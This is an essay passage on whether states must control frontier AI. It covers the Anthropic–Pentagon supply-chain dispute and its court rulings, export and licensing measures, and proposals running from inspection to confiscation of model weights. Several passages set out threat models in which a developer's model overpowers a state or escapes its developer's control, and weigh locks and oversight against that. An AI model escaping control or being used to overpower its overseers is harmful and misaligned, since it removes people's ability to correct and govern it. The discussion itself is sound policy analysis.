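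The technical ground is stronger than the political one. A manufacturer knows better than its customer where its product fails, and an engineer who warns that a bridge will not hold a tank is not interfering with military command. The political ground depends on Anthropic's own judgement about what is good for a democracy. Officials have no reason to defer to that judgement, although Anthropic may still act on it when deciding what to sell.

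Throughout the negotiations, Amodei offered to help the Department move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one. This offer is the strongest evidence against the charge of interference, because a supplier that wants to control a customer's decisions does not usually help the customer leave.

It also separates two things the government did at once. Ending a contract with a supplier whose terms are unacceptable is an ordinary exercise of civilian control, and Lin wrote that the Department was free to choose its AI vendor. Punishing the supplier for holding out is different, because it affects companies that have not yet signed anything. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, the Department bypassed ordinary procurement channels and used a rarely invoked statute. A writer in Just Security explained that the supply chain power exists to protect the most sensitive military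 systems, and warned against using it to settle an ideological dispute over contract terms.

The government's two threats are also hard to reconcile. By invoking the Defense Production Act, it would have treated Claude as essential to national security, while the designation treated Claude as a danger. Lin counted this against the government. A defender of Hegseth could reply that a product can be both indispensable and risky, as imported fuel can be. In that case, the sensible remedy would be to reduce dependence gradually, which would not require a defence contractor to stop using Claude for its accounts.

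Many people with military experience took Anthropic's side in court. A group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief in its support, as did Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary, together with the Institute for Security and Technology. Another supporting brief came from a group that included Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, and the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy organisation. The D.C. Circuit lists fifteen briefs supporting Anthropic and one supporting the Department, by Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute. The briefs show that the charge of undermining civilian control did not persuade some people who had spent their careers under it. The imbalance does not settle the argument, since a person can think the designation unlawful and still dislike the limits.

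In a statement published by the Foundation for American Innovation, defence and AI figures condemned the action against Anthropic but also wrote that Congress should define and enforce the limits on AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The America First Policy Institute, which took the other side of the dispute, agrees with them on that point.

### The California rulings of March and August

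Anthropic sued in California over Trump's order to the agencies, Hegseth's announcement, and the designation under Section 3252 of the defence procurement code. On 26 March Lin suspended all three with a preliminary injunction. In that ruling she called the Pentagon's conduct "Orwellian", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude and left it free to switch lawfully to another supplier.

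Her August ruling decided the case on the evidence, and Anthropic won on most of its claims.

- **Free speech.** The government retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. Lin relied partly on Hegseth's words, which attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". She also noted that Michael's memo treated Anthropic's statements to the press as a reason to distrust it.
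- **Fair procedure.** The government should have told Anthropic the reasons and let it respond before imposing the penalties.
- **The statute.** Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin read this as aimed at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly.
- **The required steps.** The Department had to consider less drastic measures, and its rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Lin found no real discussion of alternatives. Michael, who was negotiating the contract, had written the assessment himself, one business day after Hegseth announced the result.

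The government conceded that Hegseth had no statutory power to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Anthropic lost its separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because it had not shown that he lacked any authority for his order.

Lin's ruling leaves officials a great deal of control over military technology. The Department may decide what AI it needs, demand the terms it wants and stop buying from a company that refuses them, but it may not label a domestic company an adversary for arguing with it in public. The distinction matters for Firm B because a supplier is not really free to refuse a term if each refusal puts its whole business at risk.

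### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of September

Anthropic challenged the other half of the designation in the D.C. Circuit because the 2018 Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act sends such cases directly to that court. On 8 April three judges declined to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the burden of having a court manage military suppliers during a war. Anthropic had told the California court that the government's measures together could cost it billions of dollars in 2026, but the D.C. Circuit was considering a narrower exclusion. The judges also mentioned evidence that Anthropic's refusal had been good for its business, including Amodei's remark to employees that Claude had reached second place in the App Store.

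At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 25 September, she and Judge Gregory Katsas upheld the exclusion, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The outcome depended mostly on one verb. The 2018 law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" the product so as to deny or disrupt its use. Katsas reasoned roughly as follows:

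1. "Any person" is broader than "an adversary", so the supplier does not have to be hostile.
2. To manipulate something can simply mean to control it skilfully, and to deny something can simply mean to decline to allow it. Neither verb requires a bad motive.
3. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and it will train the next versions too.
4. So there is a risk that Anthropic will manipulate Claude so as to deny the Department some of its functions, however noble the company's intentions.

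*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, quotes the majority's view that the definition depends on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". The majority answered the point that Anthropic had no kill switch by writing that the Department could not use AI systems "trapped in amber". An army will want newer versions of Claude, and Anthropic decides how to train them.

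Henderson read the same list of verbs differently. She argued that most of them describe hostile or secret acts, so "manipulate" should mean something similar, and that Congress had been worried about nefarious actors who use deception. On her reading, the law does not cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She also warned that Anthropic's likely replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

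Her reading of the text is more convincing because ordinary speakers do not call a seller's published conditions a manipulation of the product. The majority's reasoning would also cover most of the AI industry. Every developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so every model would carry this kind of risk, and the Secretary would largely decide whom to exclude. The law requires him to find that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But the majority made that requirement fairly easy to meet by letting him make a "clean break" without examining each use of Claude by each contractor.

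The majority has a stronger argument about the product itself. Unlike a new batch of aircraft, a new version of a model might refuse tasks that the previous version performed, and testing may not reveal every refusal. A state that could not take this into account when choosing suppliers would have poor control over its own equipment. The two sides differ on whether the state needs a security designation to do so, when it could decline to buy.

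The table compares what the two courts decided.

| | California, August | D.C. Circuit, September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Can openly enforced limits count? | No | Yes, even without a bad motive |
| Why the government acted | Mainly to punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a term the Department considered essential |
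| Was later notice enough? | No | Yes, because the Department had to move quickly |
| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld, 2–1 |

The courts disagree about the government's motive but do not contradict each other on what the statutes mean. Bot Mutiny reports that the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law. On motive, Lin considered the designation together with Trump's order and Hegseth's boycott, which contained most of the hostile language. Katsas and Rao were reviewing a narrower procurement decision, which the contract dispute more plausibly explained.

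The Department may therefore keep Claude out of its own supply chain, including work by subcontractors. Contractors may still use Claude for other customers, and Lin's ruling removed the basis for the government-wide ban.

That result may change. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse expects the full court to take it, because that court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The government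 was expected to appeal against Lin's August ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

Both cases were about what the government may do to a supplier. Neither side asked whether a private company may own a model as powerful as Claude, so neither court decided that question. The September ruling is about procurement and does not prove that the state may take control of frontier AI.

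### Which version of the principle the government applied

The government's language often sounded like the state monopoly principle. Trump called Anthropic an "out-of-control" company and said that he and his officials, rather than its managers, would decide the country's fate. But the government's actions fit none of the three versions well.

Like Firm B, Anthropic did not breach the permission version, because the military used the force and did so on the state's authority. The objection to Anthropic was that it withheld approval for two further uses of its product.

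The superiority version would explain why the response was so severe, since a state that feared a rival would want to weaken it. Hegseth's attempted boycott might have seriously damaged Anthropic, and to that extent it resembles the choice Thompson described between submission and destruction. But the formal designation left the company with its model weights, computers, staff and right to train a stronger model. If Anthropic was becoming a danger to the state, excluding it from military work did not reduce that danger, and it gave the Department less opportunity to watch the company.

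The government's later conduct makes this explanation even less likely. In April, according to Lin's ruling, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new and more capable model, and press reports said the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. A government worried about a private company's military power would probably treat the more powerful model as the greater threat.

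The custody version fits this case worst, because it would require the state to hold the model itself. Even Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act would only have made Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions, so the Department could have used the model while the company still owned it. He did not carry out the threat, and the government later ordered its agencies to give up their copies.

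The government's conduct fits the interference argument better than any version of the monopoly argument. Officials wanted full control over the tools used by their own armed forces, and they removed a supplier that would not give it to them. The principle of civilian control can justify that removal, but not punishing the firm outside its defence work, and it does not determine who should own the model.

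## What a state may demand once the principle applies

Once a government has shown that a version of the state monopoly principle covers a developer, it still has to decide what to demand. Its options range from inspecting the developer to taking it over. The principle supports a demand only if meeting it would bring the developer closer to satisfying that version.

### Six demands, from inspection to ownership

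The table lists six demands in rough order of strength, and shows whether each would satisfy the three versions.

| Demand | What it involves | Permission version | Superiority version | Custody version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Officials or outside experts examine the firm's models, computers and security | No | No, but the state learns how strong the firm is | No |
| Licensing | The firm needs approval to train or offer a model, and the state can withdraw it | Yes, if the state could enforce a withdrawal | Not by itself | No |
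| Guaranteed access | The firm must let the state use the model | No | It helps if the state can run its own copy | Partly, if the state holds a copy |
| Power to block a release | The state can keep a model from customers | For releases only | No; the firm can still use the model itself | No |
| Custody of the weights | The state holds the weights, and the firm cannot run them without its consent | Yes | Yes, unless the firm can train an equally strong model | Yes |
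| Ownership | The state owns the company | Yes | Only if managers and staff obey | Yes, if the state also controls the computers |

A licence satisfies the permission version because the state authorises the firm and can revoke that authorisation. But a licensed firm can be as strong as an unlicensed one, so a licence does not satisfy the superiority version unless its conditions limit the firm's strength, for example by capping the number of computers it may run. A licence does not satisfy the custody version because the firm keeps the weights.

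Blocking a release protects the public from customers who would misuse the model. It does little to reduce the danger from Firm C, the hypothetical firm that could defeat its own state's forces, because Firm C can use the model without releasing it.

Inspection does not satisfy any version of the principle, but a state would struggle to enforce its other demands without it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how inspection could grow in stages. Companies would begin by notifying the government of large training runs, and might later have to submit a risk assessment and wait for approval. Auditors would also look for unreported runs. In one proposed method, they send a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips, and a late reply suggests that a chip is busy with undeclared work. The auditors learn whether the chip is in use, but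 not what it is computing.

Belfield would choose which models to examine mainly by the size of the training run. Ball (2025) objects in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that many such thresholds missed reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, even though they were plainly at the frontier. He would regulate the company and all its models, including those it uses only internally. His approach suits the superiority version better, because a firm could become dangerous without releasing its best model.

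### Early access and the June export order

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, is a mild form of inspection. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities and set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", as the law firm DWT (2026) explains. Developers may then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days. A draft from May had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026).

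The access period comes before a developer releases the model to other trusted partners, so it would not apply to a firm that kept its best model to itself.

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department went much further and imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Its directive required a halt to foreign use, according to *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026), but Anthropic withdrew both models from the public altogether. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that they returned on 1 July.

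The export order in effect blocked models already in use. It also shows that the US government can withdraw a developer's permission and enforce the withdrawal, as the permission version requires. Anthropic kept its weights, so the order did nothing to satisfy the custody version.

It also made the voluntary programme look less voluntary. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request, and told officials who was taking part. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* notes that the June order explicitly disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance. Conner wrote that article too, but others also describe the arrangement as a form of licensing or preapproval. The Foundation for American Innovation's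 *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes an involuntary preapproval regime, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it the worst version of licensing, because the government acts arbitrarily and after the fact.

The Center for American Progress article concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects mainly that Congress never explicitly authorised such a system and that outsiders can't read the rules. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August without publishing it, and The Information reported in November that officials were still refusing to release it.

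An unpublished licensing system can satisfy the permission version, which requires only that the state has authorised the firm. But it fits badly with Kant's argument for the monopoly, in which an official's decision binds people because it rests on a law made in everyone's name. The Center for American Progress proposes that Congress give the president a clear power to restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. The state could still act quickly, and the firm could learn the reasons for the decision and challenge it.

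### Government contracts

A state can also secure access by making it a condition of sale. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, proposed a standard clause for AI contracts. The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an "irrevocable" licence to use a contractor's AI system for any lawful government purpose during the contract. The contractor would still have owned the underlying model.

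The draft also barred refusals based on the company's own policies, but explicitly did not require retraining the model or altering its weights. A company would therefore have had to remove filters that enforced its own rules, but could probably have kept refusals trained into the model. A contract also cannot guarantee "irrevocable" use of a hosted model. A company that switched off its servers would be in breach, but the agency would be without the model until a court intervened.

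GSA has since narrowed these terms. The law firm Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the revised clause of June 2026 limits the licence to the purposes of each contract and to commercially available features. Contractors do not have to disclose their model weights. GSA took comments on the revision until 3 August, so the March wording is an abandoned draft, though some people still cite it as a government requirement.

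Even the original clause would have applied only to companies that chose to sell to the government. It would have helped with the worry about civilian control, that a supplier like Firm B may obstruct officials' use of a tool they have paid for, but it would not have weakened any firm relative to the state.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, sets out when the government could block a model's release or use:

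- The risk is foreseeable and imminent.
- It involves more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury for more than 50 people.
- It comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

Under the draft bill, only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would first have to persuade a federal court. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) notes that the judges would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or independent evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Critics pointed out that the draft does not tell judges to consider the harm from not blocking it.

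Hashim considers the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill two House members introduced in July. He argues that the draft may even make dangerous models harder to stop than under current law. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws, calling the wording "not precise enough", and has suggested that later proposals will address some of the other criticisms.

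The thresholds concern harm to people, and the word "imminent" makes them fit the superiority version poorly. If Firm C held a model that could disable the army but had no plan to use it, the firm would already violate the superiority version, yet Commerce might have nothing imminent to show a judge. The draft is closer to Nozick's view that a state may not stop someone from becoming powerful merely because they might later choose to attack. A government that holds the superiority version would need the power to act earlier, with court review to keep it from treating every successful company as a threat.

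### Cotra's two alternatives to state control

Cotra, who warned that a leading developer might overpower a state, agrees with Smith that private companies should not have the power of nations, but she does not propose that governments take the models. She considers keeping several companies at the same level, but thinks this is hard to engineer and that a tighter race leaves less room for safety work. She is more interested in two rules for developers.

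One rule would require a company that uses a model internally to sell that model to anyone. Firm C would then lose the exclusive access that makes it dangerous, because the army and the firm's competitors could buy the same model and defend themselves with it. The firm would have to sell the army a copy that runs on the army's own computers, since it could switch off a hosted service during a confrontation. It would also have to sell each model quickly, or it could build a large lead over its customers while it alone used the model.

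The rule would also let hostile governments buy a model that can defeat a state, because the model would be on the open market. A state could prevent this by blocking the sale, but then the rule would forbid the firm to use the model as well. Combining the rule with a power to block sales might be the best form of Cotra's idea, because a firm could not privately use anything too dangerous to sell. It would need an exception for safety testing, and inspectors would have to make sure that the firm did not use the exception for ordinary research.

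Cotra's other rule would require companies to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. Internal controls would keep the chief executive, or anyone else, from secretly training a model to do otherwise. If this worked, Firm C's directors could own an extremely powerful model and still be unable to use it against the courts. The firm would satisfy the superiority version without giving up its weights. But it would still have the staff and computers to retrain the model, so the safeguard depends on the controls and the outsiders who check them. Cotra accepts that both rules would need a third party to verify compliance.

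The law is not always clear, either. A month passed between the president's order that agencies stop using Anthropic's products and the ruling that suspended it. During that month, a law-abiding model in a government office would have had to decide whether the order was valid or follow someone's instructions about it. Training the model to accept court rulings would settle such a dispute only once a court had ruled.

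Still, this rule has an advantage over state custody. A model that obeys the law would also refuse an unlawful order from a minister, so it would protect citizens from officials as well as from the company. People who favour the monopoly because they fear domination have good reason to prefer this rule. Supporters of the custody version would find both of Cotra's rules inadequate, because the firm still holds the weights.

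### Ackerman's case for nationalisation

The journalist Spencer Ackerman, who considers AI a weapon of mass destruction, supports the strongest demand on the list, confiscation without compensation. Many readers thought his October 2026 column proposed a bailout, so he published a longer version that begins by explaining that he wants to pay the owners nothing. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026), he acknowledges that he had not known France paid industry huge sums when it nationalised companies in the 1980s. He calls the matter "a sovereignty question" and suggests using the Defense Production Act.

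That law is a weak basis for confiscation, because making a company supply the government is different from taking the company. The US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property, and in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. Ackerman's plan would almost certainly need a new statute, and the government would probably have to pay the owners.

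His argument also rests on a premise he is unsure of. He suspects that the industry's frightening forecasts may be meant to inflate share prices, and wonders whether the companies are building an "extinction machine", committing fraud, or both. If they are only committing fraud, there is no weapon, and the state monopoly principle gives no reason to seize anything. His concern about jobs does not depend on there being a weapon, but it is an argument about economic policy.

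Anthropic's draft bill sets a threshold of harm for blocking a model in advance, which Ackerman also reads as permission for a model to kill or seriously injure up to 50 people. The threshold does not make smaller harms acceptable, just as a rule for closing dangerous factories does not permit smaller accidents.

A government's stake in a developer can also be too small to give it much control. *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (Masnick, 2026) says that in July 2026 Trump was planning to discuss public stakes in AI companies with their bosses, and that later reports suggested OpenAI was discussing a 5% stake. A 5% shareholder receives a share of any profits but cannot normally dismiss the management. A state with that stake would have less control over a model than a regulator that could block it.

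### From "the state must be supreme" to "the state must own"

A state's need to remain supreme over a powerful developer that might rival it does not by itself require the state to own the developer. People often argue that it does, but they would also have to show that nothing short of ownership would keep the state supreme. The United States is supreme over Lockheed Martin, which builds its fighter aircraft, without owning the company. Ownership also doesn't guarantee supremacy, since many states have lost power in military coups despite owning every gun in the army.

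Ball writes that governments often work through incentives, and that governing something does not mean controlling it absolutely. Under his proposal, the state would authorise private bodies to certify developers, and developers that joined would receive protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. This voluntary scheme could suit Firm A, which sells a general assistant, but it would do nothing about a firm that wanted to defy the state.

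R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for central management or public ownership. This pattern is a reason to look closely at the latest call, but it does not prove the call wrong, because earlier technologies may not have given a company the means to defeat a state.

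A better argument for state ownership is that inspectors usually know less than the engineers they inspect, and an owner can replace the managers without first proving that they broke a rule. Both are real advantages, but the new managers would depend on the same engineers. And if Firm C is strong enough to ignore the loss of its licence, it can also ignore a law transferring its shares to the Treasury. The state therefore has to act while it can still enforce its decisions, and at that stage weaker demands could also work.

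The state should therefore begin with the weakest demand that would be effective. For Firm A, that means inspection, plus a licence if its model is a means of force. For Firm B, the military's supplier, the state can negotiate for a copy of the model that it can run itself and guaranteed notice before the firm cuts off access, and it can refuse to buy on other terms.

Firm C would have to give up sole control of its model. The state could either take the weights or require a lock that lets the model run only when several parties approve. Belfield describes chips that would apply a similar lock to large training runs, using cryptographic approval, although the technology still needs development. If the parties included a court or an independent body, neither the directors nor the government could use the model alone. This would satisfy the superiority version and answer Locke's worry about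 protecting people from one another by subjecting them to a more dangerous ruler.

### How long custody of one firm's weights would last

The custody version has a practical difficulty even for those who accept it, because other developers may soon catch up. If a government took the leading firm's weights on 1 January, a rival three months behind would have an equally capable model by about 1 April. AISI found that recent open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If that gap continued, a model comparable on those tasks would become available for anyone to download at some point between the start of May and the start of August.

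The government would also need the firm's staff and computers to train better models and stay ahead. To keep its monopoly, it would have to take rivals' weights, stop people from publishing models and somehow restrain developers abroad. The custody version can therefore expand from taking one company's files to controlling the whole industry.

A delay of a few months could still be enough. If one model can settle a conflict, its holder may need it only once, and when research is very fast, the same delay would cover far more progress. But this argument supports acting against a particular Firm C at a particular time, and gives little support to taking the weights of today's developers as a permanent arrangement.

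The law makes open models harder to restrain, at least in the United States. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) says a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating them. Vagle argues that any licensing system for weights should include free-speech protections. Contracts are also a poor way to restrain open models. PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, called the obligations that GSA's revised clause would pass on to open-weight developers unworkable.

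Khawam thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious one, because someone who has downloaded a model still needs them to run it at scale. Belfield would make access to large numbers of advanced chips conditional on accepting regulation.

Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that a government holding an open model's weights can use it on its own terms, whatever the vendor's policies or finances. He goes too far in claiming that open models have already reached the frontier. Still, for many tasks an army might reasonably accept a model that is several months old if nobody can switch it off.

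### Countries that depend on a foreign firm

Weber's monopoly applies only within a state's own territory, and most countries have no leading AI developer. Their armies and police may come to depend on an American company, and on an American government that can order the company to stop serving them. One example is the June export order, which the Brennan Center (2026) described as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5.

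In *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, Reddy considers what American control over releases means for other countries' access and independence. Conner notes that nobody outside the process knows whether the unpublished framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

The permission version gives such a country authority over what happens on its territory. It can license a foreign firm's services, inspect local datacentres and forbid its police to use a model that runs abroad. It cannot order the firm to keep a server running in Virginia. If the firm could disable the country's government, the reasons behind the superiority version would apply to the firm as they do to a domestic one, but the country would have no legal power to break it up or take its weights.

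The principle gives other states even less of a claim against the firm's own government, because it concerns private bodies. Most states have always coexisted with stronger ones, and most have no nuclear weapons, yet they still hold Weber's monopoly at home. A country that dislikes depending on the US government has to appeal to treaties, alliances or international law.

If the United States took custody of its leading firms' model weights, foreign buyers would be worse off, because they would face a single supplier with an army instead of several firms. Every other state could cite the same principle to demand the most powerful AI for itself, but they cannot all have it.

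Belfield compares a private project, a national one and a partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and the companies. He ranks them on seven properties, with 1 as the best:

| Property | Private | National | US-led allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
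| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The rankings are his own judgement, and he acknowledges that the field has no consensus. He objects to a national project mainly because other states may fear an attack on their security or sovereignty and respond by racing or threatening conflict. He models the partnership on the F-35 fighter programme, which places allies in tiers according to what they pay. Each tier has different rights to technology and a different place in the queue for aircraft. The programme is notorious for delays and rising costs.

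Allies in such a partnership would have a say over a system they depend on, which Ukraine lacked with Starlink. Countries outside it would still face a foreign project, backed by more governments. They could keep open weights on their own computers, buy from suppliers in more than one country, or require a foreign firm to deliver a working copy of its model before they rely on it. A country with a large market can insist on getting that copy, but a small one may have to accept the terms the firm and its government offer.
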